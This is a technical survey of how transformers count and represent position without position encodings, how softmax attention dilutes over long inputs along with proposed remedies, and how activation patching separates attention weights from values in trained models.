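A token's position is the number of tokens up to and including it. A causal model can therefore find positions without position encodings if it can count everything it sees. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one layer is enough. Their proof is `selector_width` with every visible token selected, and it uses three coordinates of the residual stream:

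| Coordinate | BOS token | Every other token | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Gives all tokens the same key |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Is the value that the head reads |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Receives the head's output |

Because the keys are equal, attention is uniform. If the BOS token is position 1, its weight at position t is 1/t, and the head writes this weight into the third coordinate. An MLP with enough hidden units can then convert 1/t into t.

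A second theorem shows how later layers can use the result. If the residual stream contains the position, a head can form the query (1, −t) at position t and the key (i, 1) at position i. Their dot product is i − t, so the score falls by one for each step back in the text. The head can add this to a content-based score to favor nearby tokens. The first layer's weight on the BOS token therefore helps determine where the second layer attends.

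The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist in exact arithmetic, but with bfloat16 rounding the head would already write the same value at positions 190 and 191.

The construction also depends on a first token that differs from the others. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that in practice an instruction at the start of the prompt can take the place of a BOS token. But if a text consists of only one repeated token, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The same holds in every later layer. Rotary encodings don't change this, because they affect only the queries and keys.

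Chang and Bisk (2025) confirm the prediction in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*. They trained small models to give the running count in sequences of one repeated token. Without a BOS token, models with no position encodings or with rotary ones reached only 2% accuracy, about what a model would get by giving the same answer at all 50 positions. Adding one raised both kinds to 100% at the training length. These models need the BOS token, but the paper leaves open exactly how they use it.

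### What models without position encodings learn

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million weights on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting, usually with lengths of up to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. Across the tasks, models without position encodings did best on unseen lengths. To find out how these models represent position, the researchers compared their attention patterns with those of models that had explicit encodings. The patterns were most similar to those of models with the encoding from the T5 language model, which adds a learned number to the attention score depending on the distance between tokens. They were least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encodings.

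They conclude that models without positional encodings learn something like relative positions. The comparison is weak evidence about the mechanism, because it uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, one from each model, so a single matching pair is enough for a small distance. It also doesn't show whether any head writes 1/t or whether an MLP converts it into a position.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested the idea differently, by training models on data in which the important positions were at either the beginning or the end. A causal model without position encodings learned the preference for the beginning but not the one for the end. A model that had reconstructed its own position encodings should have been able to learn both. The paper concludes that a causal mask favours early tokens and doesn't inherently act as a position encoding. This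 is consistent with the theorem, which is about what weights could do, but it suggests that training often fails to find such weights.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rival account that needs no BOS token. In a newly initialised model, the weight matrices are small, so the scores are nearly equal and attention is nearly uniform. The head therefore averages all the vectors so far. If these are random and unrelated, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average at position m is 1/m of the variance of a single vector. Later positions have smaller attention outputs as a result. The residual connection preserves this difference through layer normalisation, because it adds the output to a vector whose typical size doesn't depend on position.

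Chi and colleagues fed random vectors into a model with frozen random weights and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier could estimate positions, and it did better the more layers the model had. They then examined a model they had trained on ordinary web text without position encodings. Its lowest layer still had nearly uniform attention and a variance that fell with position, but the higher layers deviated from the theory. Their derivation assumes that all tokens are different. In a text that repeats one token, nothing cancels and the variance doesn't shrink, so the theory also predicts the failure that Chang and Bisk observed without a BOS token.

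A third proposal comes from Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. They observe that vectors at nearby positions are more similar than vectors far apart, in both trained and randomly initialised models, and suggest that a model could reconstruct positions from these similarities. Uniform attention would produce this pattern, since the averages at positions 99 and 100 have 99 tokens in common. For unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions s and t, with s the earlier, is about √(s/t):

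| Signal under uniform attention | Position 25 | Position 100 | Position 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the BOS token | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Spread of the average, relative to one vector | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Similarity to the average at position 25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three accounts are compatible, because one head with uniform attention would produce all three signals. They differ in what a later layer would have to measure: the amount of one fixed vector, the overall size of the output, or its similarity to other outputs. Finding a signal with a classifier doesn't show that the model uses it. Neither Kazemnejad and colleagues nor Chi and colleagues altered one of these signals inside a trained model to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so it is still unknown which signal matters in practice.

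### Counting beyond the training length

Explicit position encodings give a model another way to measure a count, but not all of them work beyond the training length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) explains why learned absolute encodings fail on a simpler task, copying a token from a fixed distance back. These encodings have a separate vector for every position, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained. In the paper's experiments, models with these encodings trained on at most 16 tokens fell to near chance on longer sequences. With rotary encodings, accuracy at 48 tokens was still 83%.

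Chang and Bisk avoid the problem of untrained positions by starting the numbering of each sequence at a random integer. This trains all the position vectors and means that a token's position number no longer gives its count. They compared models with one, two and four layers on several tasks, including three that are relevant here. In the first, the model counts copies of one token, starting from a number given at the beginning, so it learns the larger number words without ever seeing that many tokens. In the second, it counts copies of one token modulo 10. In the third, the sequence mixes ten types of token, and at each position the model gives the number of tokens of the current type so far.

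The table gives the accuracy of the four-layer models at positions beyond the training length, for the best of five runs, with the median in brackets. The "single coordinate" encoding writes the position as a number into one dimension.

| Position encoding | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Ten token types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% (39.2%) | 11.8% (11.8%) | 100% (100%) |
| Sinusoidal | 48.6% (36.7%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (99.8%) |
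| Learned absolute | 51.9% (26.6%) | 100% (99.9%) | 100% (99.9%) |
| Rotary | 98.9% (96.6%) | 11.8% (11.8%) | 52.5% (47.6%) |
| Single coordinate | 83.8% (30.7%) | 12.1% (10.2%) | 98.2% (95.4%) |

These figures are optimistic because Chang and Bisk report the best result from any point in training. Even so, no encoding does well on all three tasks.

In the modulo task, the successful models appear to subtract positions. Each token attends to the first token and compares their position numbers modulo 10. If the numbering starts at 37 and the current token is number 45, the difference is 8, so it is the ninth token. The first token is again the reference, but here attention only retrieves its position vector, which differs from sequence to sequence. The size of the attention weight doesn't carry the count. Models with rotary position encodings or none can't distinguish the first token from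 other identical tokens. Adding a BOS token gave both perfect accuracy at the training length, but on longer sequences they reached at most about 42% with rotary encodings and 10% without encodings.

For ten token types, Chang and Bisk propose a mechanism that does rely on the size of the attention weights. The causal mask lets the first layer identify the first token because the sequence is varied. Using that token as a reference, the model computes 1/n and k/n at position n, where k is the number of tokens of the current type. A later step computes k from these two values. The results without position encodings fit this account. On longer sequences, the best one-layer model reached only 9.3%, while the best two-layer model reached 94.1%.

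The test sequences for this task were longer than the training sequences, but no token type occurred more than ten times in either, so the perfect scores don't mean that the models learned to count higher. When models in the histogram experiments failed on longer sequences, the counts had grown with the length. Unfamiliar counts may therefore be a greater obstacle than length.

Rotary encodings probably do badly on this task because they make a token's attention score change with distance, so the total weight on a token type depends on where its copies are as well as how many there are. Chang and Bisk found that position affected the scores more in rotary models than in those with other encodings, and that a BOS token didn't help. But the best rotary model in *Contextual Counting* learned the same mechanism as the best model without encodings. It did so using the coordinates that rotate most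 slowly, which hardly change with distance. Rotary encodings therefore allow attention based on token type alone, but models don't always learn it.

Of the three tasks, only the one with a shifted start requires counts larger than any in training. The rotary model did well on it when the test sequences were twice as long as the training sequences, but failed when they were four times as long. Chang and Bisk know of no solution to this task that a transformer could learn and that would work at every length. A single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, reached 100% on longer sequences in all three tasks.

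Chang and Bisk take their results as evidence against RASP's treatment of counting as a basic operation of transformers. Their experiments show that training on short sequences is a poor way to find weights that count, even in models with four times as many layers as `selector_width` needs. The experiments don't refute the constructions behind RASP, which show only that such weights exist.

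## Dilution of attention in long inputs

A counting model may fail on longer texts because the counts or positions are unfamiliar. It may also fail because the softmax gives every visible token some weight, so the tokens that a head should ignore take up more of the attention as their number grows.

### A fixed margin in a growing text

Suppose one token matches the query and scores g higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. This gap is the logit margin. The class-mass formula gives the match a weight of

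```
a = exp(g) / ( exp(g) + n - 1 )
```

If the matching token's score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 148 times the weight of any one of them. Among 1,000 tokens, it gets 13% of the attention, because the other 999 together have more weight. Among 100,000 tokens, its share falls to 0.15%, an effect called dilution. To keep half the attention among n tokens, the match needs a margin of ln(n − 1), which grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

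Dilution affects heads that select a fixed number of tokens. If matching tokens make up the same proportion of every text, their total attention weight stays constant as texts get longer, although the weight of each one falls. A head that computes a frequency by uniform attention therefore loses only numerical precision.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. If the highest and lowest scores are at most δ apart, every weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n, so the weights all go to zero as n grows. A transformer with a finite vocabulary can't prevent this by producing ever larger scores, because its input vectors lie in a bounded region. Averages of those vectors stay within the same bounds, and an MLP, being continuous, maps a closed, bounded region to another one. The scores in every layer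 therefore have bounds that don't depend on the length of the text.

How soon this matters depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens into two Gemma models and found an average δ of 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. In a head with a δ of 5.69, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention. But the largest δ in the 7B model was 32.74, which would allow one token to keep nearly all the attention even among a trillion. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the sharpest heads disperse at realistic lengths.

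The researchers also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the size of the set. In larger sets, the item with the highest attention score is also more likely to be the wrong one, so always picking that item would not be a safe remedy.

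### Leakage into a count

As in CountAttend, unselected tokens inflate a count read from a reference token. If they score g below the matches, each of them counts as exp(−g) of a match. With a reference token that scores the same as a match, inverting its weight x gives

```
1/x - 1 = w + (n - w) exp(-g)
```

where w is the number of matches and n is the number of tokens apart from the reference. With ten matches among 1,000 tokens and a margin of 5, the 990 unselected tokens leak as much weight as 6.7 matches, so the head reads 16.7 instead of 10. To keep the error below one half, the margin must exceed ln(2 × 990), or about 7.6.

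| Tokens | Weight of a single match, margin 5 | Reading for ten matches, margin 5 | Margin needed to read ten correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 77.3 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 684 | 12.2 |

If all texts have the same length, the leak does little harm. Among 1,000 tokens, eleven matches read as 17.7, about one more than ten matches do, so an MLP can learn to subtract 6.7. But among 2,000 tokens, ten matches read as 23.4, and the same MLP would output about 17. This could explain why some models count well at the training length and badly beyond it, although the studies of those models didn't measure the leak.

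The leak also contains information about length. With a margin of zero, the formula gives n, so a model can find its position from the weight on the first token. A fixed token's weight falls as n grows, which helps a head measure length but causes errors in a head that retrieves or counts matches.

A model could use one head to correct the other. Subtracting n exp(−g) from the reading of 16.7 and dividing by 1 − exp(−g) gives 10 again. This correction is exact only if all unselected tokens have the same score, but in ordinary text some of them are near matches. A token that scores only 2 below the real matches counts as 0.14 of a match, and the number of such tokens depends on the content as well as the length.

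### Attention entropy

Researchers often measure dilution by the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ a_i ln a_i. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln n if attention is uniform over n tokens. High entropy isn't always a fault, since a reference head with no leak has an entropy of ln(1+w), which rises with the count.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, measured the entropy of attention heads in a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On longer texts, the heads' average entropy began to rise steeply at about the same point as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

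They then multiplied all attention scores by a constant without retraining the model. A factor of 1.2 reduced the perplexity at 4,000 tokens from 327 to 16 on a benchmark of books. The intervention is better evidence than the correlation that dilution contributes to the failure, because it moved the turning points of both curves. The model needed factors of about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 at two, four and eight times the training length. These are close to the 1.23, 1.46 and 1.69 that the formula predicts for a head with a margin of 3, since each doubling of the length adds ln 2 to the required margin.

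Using a single factor of 1.8 for all heads doubled the perplexity at the original length and left it at 199 at 16,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, the perplexity at 16,000 tokens fell to 30. Within a layer, heads with concentrated attention needed larger factors than heads with dispersed attention.

Scaling the scores didn't help a similar model with rotary position encodings. The turning points hardly moved for any factor between 0.8 and 1.4, so the model's failure on long texts must have another cause, at least in part.

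### Searching a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution at a much larger scale. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to find the document that answers a query. The input contains all the documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, and the model has to output the code of the right one. Document tokens attend only within their own document, while the query attends to everything. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000, or up to about 950,000 tokens, with 400 web search queries from the MS MARCO dataset.

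The table compares this model with a dense retriever, which represents each document by a single vector and picks the document whose vector is most similar to the query's. The last two columns give medians for layer 19, where the first digit of the model's answer is determined.

| Documents | Correct answers | Correct answers, dense retriever | Attention on the right document, six retrieval heads | Size of its contribution relative to the layer's attention output |
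|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 0.823 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0.478 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 0.102 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The dense retriever has no softmax over documents, but its accuracy also falls by three quarters. Much of the decline therefore comes from the search becoming harder. Dilution could explain the gap between the two models, which appears between 1,000 and 2,500 documents.

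The layer's attention output shrank by only 36%. Since the weights sum to one, a head that puts little weight on the right document still outputs an average of about the usual size, and here that average came mostly from wrong documents. The median cosine similarity between outputs for different queries also rose from 0.47 to 0.90.

Dilution explains less than half of the collapse that Gollapudi and colleagues attribute to it, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their measurements, the odds of attention on the right document (its weight divided by the weight of all the others) fell by a factor of about 2,800 between 500 and 10,000 documents. Having twenty times as many documents would account for a factor of 20, or 3.00 of the 7.94 drop in the natural log of the odds. With dilution alone, the right document would have kept about 19% of the attention instead of 0.2%.

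The rest came from a fall in the document's score relative to the others. Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9. Its keys can't have caused this, because each document attends only to itself, and a check showed that changes in the codes made almost no difference. The query vector must have changed. Attention in earlier layers may have mixed too many wrong documents into it, which would make the lower score an indirect effect of dilution. The measurements don't rule out other effects of an unfamiliar input size.

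Some failures happen before normalisation. The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so dilution within a head can't make it rank the wrong document first. With 500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of queries. With 10,000, this was true for only 8%. (One of the paper's tables lists nearly 100% for this measure at every size, which contradicts the text.)

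Six other heads in the same layer behaved as attention sinks and gave each of the N documents 1/N of the attention. This weight depends on N, but the heads don't necessarily transmit N. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of each document, which always has the same value vector. To transmit N, such a head would also need to attend to a reference token with a different value vector.

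### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required margin grows with ln n, a simple remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows the same way. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this SSMax and gives each head a learned constant s:

```
a_i = exp( s ln(n) z_i ) / sum over j of exp( s ln(n) z_j )
```

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after a model with 162 million parameters learned a free scaling factor for every length up to 1,024, and the learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. With SSMax, a token that scores more than 1/s above all others gets nearly all the weight as the text grows. For example, when s = 0.43, a token that scores 5 above the others gets more than 99.9% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. If all scores differ by less than 1/s, every weight still goes to zero as the text grows.

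Nakanishi trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 20,000. The models with SSMax predicted text well up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model did much worse at those lengths. Nakanishi also changed the rotary encodings before testing, which harmed the standard model even on short texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) independently reports that SSMax improved performance on long inputs, both with rotary encodings and with its own position encoding.

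Gollapudi and colleagues tried SSMax and two other changes in their document search. One added a learned constant to the softmax denominator. The other, which they call routing, ranked the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and let the later layers attend only to the best 256. These are the percentages of correct answers on MS MARCO:

| Change | 2,500 documents | 5,000 documents | 10,000 documents |
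|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Added constant | 45.2 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| SSMax | 49.8 | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| Routing | 50.7 | 38.2 | 18.8 |
| SSMax and routing | 50.0 | 38.2 | 20.5 |

(For 10,000 documents, the paper's text gives 17.8 for SSMax and 20.0 for the combination.)

The routing result is good evidence that the number of documents matters. Routing keeps the documents that score highest and are hardest to tell apart, so most of the gain must come from removing thousands of lower-scoring documents.

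With SSMax, the right document got only 2% of the attention among 10,000 documents, but that was eleven times its share without SSMax. The unmodified model gave the right document a similar share among 5,000 documents and had a similar accuracy, 18.8% compared with 16.5% for SSMax. SSMax was less reliable on LIMIT, a test that asks which person likes a given thing. With 10,000 documents, it answered only 1.3% of LIMIT queries correctly, compared with 13.5% for SSMax with routing and 2.9% for the dense retriever.

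For a count code, SSMax removes the leak if the margin is large enough. In the example with ten matches among 1,000 tokens, the leak falls from 6.7 matches to 0.0004. But the reference token must then score exactly the same as the matches, because SSMax multiplies any difference between their scores by a factor that grows with length. If the matches score 0.1 higher, an ordinary softmax multiplies the reading by exp(0.1), or 1.11, at every length, and an MLP can learn to correct for that. With SSMax and s = 0.43, ten matches read as 13.5 among 1,000 tokens and 16.4 among 100,000, even without any leak.

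### Adding a constant to the denominator

The added constant hardly helped with retrieval. With a learned threshold b, the weights are

```
a_i = exp(z_i) / ( exp(b) + sum over j of exp(z_j) )
```

This multiplies all the ordinary weights by the same number, so the right document's weight doesn't increase relative to the weights of the wrong ones. A head whose scores are all low writes a smaller output, mixed in the same proportions.

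The experiment is a weak test of the constant's effect at inference, because Gollapudi and colleagues used the constant only in training and switched it off for evaluation. Switching it back on raised accuracy for 10,000 documents only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

The constant could matter more for counting. The token weights no longer sum to one, and their total is

```
S = Z / ( Z + exp(b) ),   where Z = sum over j of exp(z_j)
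```

If a head gives w tokens a score of b each and ignores the rest, S is w/(1+w). If those tokens share a value vector, the length of the head's output encodes the count, as it would with a reference token whose value is zero. A coordinate that is 1 for every token would average to S instead of 1, so the constant would remove the obstacle that Behrens and colleagues found in models with a softmax and no BOS token.

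This is an inference from the formula. Gollapudi and colleagues tested retrieval, not counting, and didn't check whether later layers use S. The constant also doesn't remove the contribution of non-matching tokens, so ten matches among 1,000 tokens with a margin of 5 would still give a count of about 16.7.

### Weights of exactly zero

A different approach is to replace the softmax with a function that can give tokens no weight at all. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use α-entmax, which for α = 1.5 is

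```
a_i = ( max(0, z_i/2 - t) )²
```

The threshold t is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Every token with z_i/2 below t gets a weight of exactly zero, so adding more such tokens does not change the other tokens' weights.

If k tokens share the highest score and all others score at least 2/√k lower, each of the k tokens gets 1/k of the weight. A single match therefore gets all the weight if it leads by at least 2, whatever the length of the text. With ten matches and a reference token that scores the same, k is 11 and a margin of 0.61 is enough. The reference token then gets exactly 1/11 of the weight, which gives a count of 10 whether the text has 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

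The same cutoff can also prevent a head from measuring counts and frequencies. If a reference token scores at least 2/√w below w matches, it gets no weight and the count is lost. For 100 matches, a gap of 0.2 is enough, whereas a softmax would only rescale the reading. Frequencies are lost even more easily. If half of 1,000 tokens score just 0.1 lower than the other half, they get no weight at all, while a softmax would still give them 47.5%. A head can compute an average with entmax only if its scores are almost exactly equal.

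Vasylenko and colleagues recognised that entmax may ignore too many tokens. Their version, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by a learned factor that can rise or fall with the logarithm of the length, depending on the head and the query. They trained small models on inputs of 64 tokens and larger language models, with 420 million parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracies on longer inputs:

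| Method | Associative recall, 1,024 times the training length | Reversing a sequence, 4 times | Sorting, 4 times | Finding one item in a text, 8 times (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SSMax | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 9.3% | 28.5% | 57.8% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 95.3% | 96.4% | 79.7% | 97.4% |

In the language models, exact zeros alone helped little, since plain entmax did hardly better than softmax. SSMax did far better. None of the tasks requires a model to output a count. Sorting comes closest, since a model can sort by counting, and all four methods scored 0% on it at eight times the training length.

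Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, tested sparse attention on tasks that depend on word frequency. Their method uses entmax to choose blocks of 64 tokens and a softmax within the chosen blocks. They adapted existing language models to it and compared it with full attention and with two methods, NSA and InfLLMv2, that always keep a fixed number of blocks. Each sparse method skipped about three quarters of the text. These are the scores of the models with 8 billion parameters on inputs of 16,000 tokens:

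| Task | Full attention | DashAttention | InfLLMv2 | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest retrieval task | 96.0 | 86.0 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Common words | 49.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Frequent words | 78.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

NSA lost most of its ability to retrieve but only about ten points on frequent words. This makes sense if part of the text is enough to estimate which words are frequent, whereas retrieval fails when the method skips the block with the answer. Skipping blocks would harm an exact count more than such an estimate, since a head can't count occurrences in the skipped blocks. But the results aren't consistent across model sizes. With 3 billion parameters, DashAttention scored 42.7 on frequent words and full attention only 19.3.

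### Changing only the training

*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses "dilution" in a different sense, to mean the loss of attention from a text's content to sinks and favoured positions. This can happen at any length. In a 4,096-token example from the training of Qwen2.5-7B, five tokens at the start received 30.1% of the attention, and the context content received 13.5%.

For each training example, the method first takes two gradient steps on temporary weights, which helps the model focus on the example's content, and then updates the permanent weights. During training, all context tokens can attend to each other, so the first token is no longer the only one that every other token can attend to. These changes cut the attention on the sink 529-fold and raised the context's share to 41.4%. On the common-words task with 16,000 tokens, the score rose to 81.1%, compared with 72.9% after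 ordinary fine-tuning and 66.7% before any fine-tuning.

The improvement doesn't show that the model can count common words without the first token as a reference. Pei and colleagues measured the smaller sink during training, with the modified mask, but the model answers questions with an ordinary causal mask. Even a weight 529 times smaller can vary with the count, since the reduction is about what results from increasing the gap between the attention scores of the selected tokens and the reference token by 6.3. Finding out whether the model uses that weight would require changing it while the model runs.

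## Interventions that separate the weights from the values

A head's weights and values are separate factors in its output, so an experimenter can change either one and hold the other fixed. The experimenter can then test whether a difference between two texts reaches the output through the weights or through the values.

### Swapping weights and values between two prompts

Take two prompts, A and B, of equal length. Run the model on both and record the head's weights and transformed values at the same position. Then run A again with B's weights in place of its own, and once more with its own weights but B's values. Writing a_i for the weights and f_i for the transformed values, the head's outputs are:

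```
A unchanged:       sum over i of a_i(A) f_i(A)
weights swapped:   sum over i of a_i(B) f_i(A)
values swapped:    sum over i of a_i(A) f_i(B)
```

The later layers then run on the altered output, and the experimenter checks whether the model's answer moves from A's towards B's. This is a form of activation patching, the method of copying part of one run into another.

The results are easiest to interpret for heads whose mechanism is known. Suppose both prompts have a BOS token followed by ten letters and end in "a". Prompt A contains three "a"s and prompt B contains seven. One head is Tracr's `selector_width` head, which gives only the BOS token the value 1 and so outputs 1/(1+w) for w copies of "a". The other averages uniformly over the ten letters, with the value 1 for "a" and 0 for other tokens.

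| Weights from | Values from | Reference head | Count computed from it | Uniform head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/4 | 3 | 3/10 |
| B | A | 1/8 | 7 | 3/10 |
| A | B | 1/4 | 3 | 7/10 |
| B | B | 1/8 | 7 | 7/10 |

In the reference head, swapping the weights changes the count from 3 to 7, and swapping the values leaves it at 3. In the uniform head, the weights are 1/10 everywhere in both prompts, so swapping them leaves the frequency at 0.3, while swapping the values changes it to 0.7.

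One head outputs the class mass of the BOS token, and the other outputs the class mass of "a". The BOS mass changes with the token's weight, and the "a" mass changes with the number of positions that hold an "a".

The reference head's result depends on the BOS token having the same value in both prompts. *BOS Summary* reports that the BOS token's vector is nearly the same for all inputs in two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's modification makes the BOS token collect information about the prompt, so its vector varies with the input. In a model changed that way, swapping the values could matter too.

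A change in a head's output when its weights are swapped between prompts doesn't alone show that the weights encode an amount. The swap also changes the output of a head that copies a name from position 4 in one prompt and position 9 in the other, because it puts the weight on the wrong position. Shuffling the weights among the ten letters distinguishes the two cases. The reference head's output stays the same because every letter has the value 0, but the copying head would copy something else.

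Lindner and colleagues suggest testing interpretability methods on compiled models, whose mechanism is known in advance. They regard passing such a test as a minimum requirement. Both heads in the table are available in Tracr, so a researcher could check a patching procedure on them before applying it to a trained model.

### What the two results mean for routing and payload

The idea that attention weights route information and values carry it fits the uniform head reasonably well. That head attends equally to every position and averages the marks, although no single value contains the frequency. The idea fits the reference head badly, because the value that head collects is always 1 and so carries no information.

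One could reply that "routing" and "payload" are only names for two factors in a formula, and that the formula doesn't specify where information lies. This is algebraically correct. The reference head's output is still a sum of weights times values, and both rows of swapped results are consistent with that factorisation.

But people use the factorisation to draw conclusions about information, and some of these are wrong for the reference head. Someone tracing its output back through the values would find that the BOS token contributes everything and the letters contribute nothing. Yet changing one more letter to an "a" changes the output from 1/4 to 1/5, because the letters' keys affect the softmax denominator. The reply therefore justifies the formula, but not the common habit of treating a token's weighted value as its whole influence on the head.

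Patching the queries and keys separately shows which of them carries the count. Both prompts end in "a", so in a first layer without position information they have the same query, and patching it has no effect. Patching the keys changes the count to 7. The keys therefore carry the count as information about which tokens match, and it becomes an amount only when the softmax divides up the weight.

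### Patching trained models

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found an attention-head mechanism in Llama 2 7B that depends almost entirely on values. They studied how the model reassembles a word split into pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They measured success by how closely the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, resembled the vector for the unsplit word.

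Busigin and Pinter paired word splits that the model reconstructed well with splits that it reconstructed badly. In one set of 6,409 pairs, the second piece was the same and the first differed, as in "po-or" and "err-or". Copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them, measured by similarity to the successful run's word. Three heads accounted for most of this. When they patched the components separately, the values at the first piece carried nearly all of the effect. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference.

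In a second set of pairs, the first piece was the same and the second differed. The second piece could have changed the weights through its query, but the attention outputs stayed very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying the output closed only 1% of the gap. This task therefore fits the usual reading that the weights stay much the same and the values carry the identity of the first piece.

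The experiment provides little evidence about counting, because every prompt had the same number of pieces and a swap can only locate differences between the two prompts. If the prompts had contained different numbers of matching tokens, swapping the weights in the same heads might have had an effect.

Other heads give the opposite result. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question asked for the letter inside the star. The researchers chose pairs of images and questions so that transferring each kind of information would lead to a different letter.

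Some heads, which they call binding heads, work at the word for the shape and find the matching panel. Other heads, called relay heads, carry the panel's location to the position where the model answers. On 500 pairs that the researchers hadn't used to select the heads, they found:

| Heads | What they copied from the other run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Queries | The model looked for the other run's shape in its own image (81.0%) |
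| Binding | Keys of the image | The model looked for its own shape in the other run's layout (83.1%) |
| Binding | Queries and keys | The model used the other run's panel location (95.0%) |
| Binding | Values of the image | The answer did not change (95.4%) |
| Relay | Values | The model used the other run's panel location (87.5%) |

Gandikota and colleagues explain the result for binding heads by proposing that the values carry only locations, which are the same in both images, and that the queries and keys determine which location the head collects. As in the reference head, the available values are fixed and only the weights differ between prompts. But here the weights select one of several values, which is ordinary routing, so the information is a location rather than an amount.

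The relay heads then carry the same location in their values. Information can therefore be in the weights at one layer and in the values at the next. A binding head turns a match between queries and keys into a vector and writes it to the residual stream, where a later head can read it as a value. Once a reference head has written its count to the stream, a later head could read that as a value too.

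### Holding attention constant

A more drastic intervention is to give a head the same weights for every input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three model families from 2018 to 2021 that read a whole text at once. They replaced each head's computed attention weights with that head's average weights over many texts, while the values still depended on the input.

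A small classifier was trained on vectors from the frozen models and tested on six language tasks. Replacing all the attention weights lowered performance by 8% on average, but replacing half made little difference. Models that performed better to begin with lost more.

The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version in which each token attends only to itself:

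| Task | Original weights | Average weights | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Finding names requires information from other tokens, but fixed weights provide most of it. Judging grammaticality depends much more on computing the weights for each input, and the score falls by a third without this. The paper gives 20% as the largest relative drop, which doesn't match this row. The classifier was also trained on the altered vectors, so it could adapt to what remained. The tests therefore measure what a new classifier can extract, which may be more than the original later layers could use.

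Making the weights constant does not change the uniform head, whose weights were constant already, but it stops the reference head from counting. If half the prompts contain three "a"s and half contain seven, the reference head's average BOS weight is 3/16, which gives a count of 16/3 − 1, or about 4.3, for every prompt. None of Hassid and colleagues' tasks requires a count, so a small average drop in performance is compatible with some heads having lost the ability to count.

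More recent work freezes attention in models that predict the next token. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) stopped training halfway, replaced the weights of a quarter of the heads with averages, and continued training. They chose the heads whose weights varied least. Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Choosing heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model.

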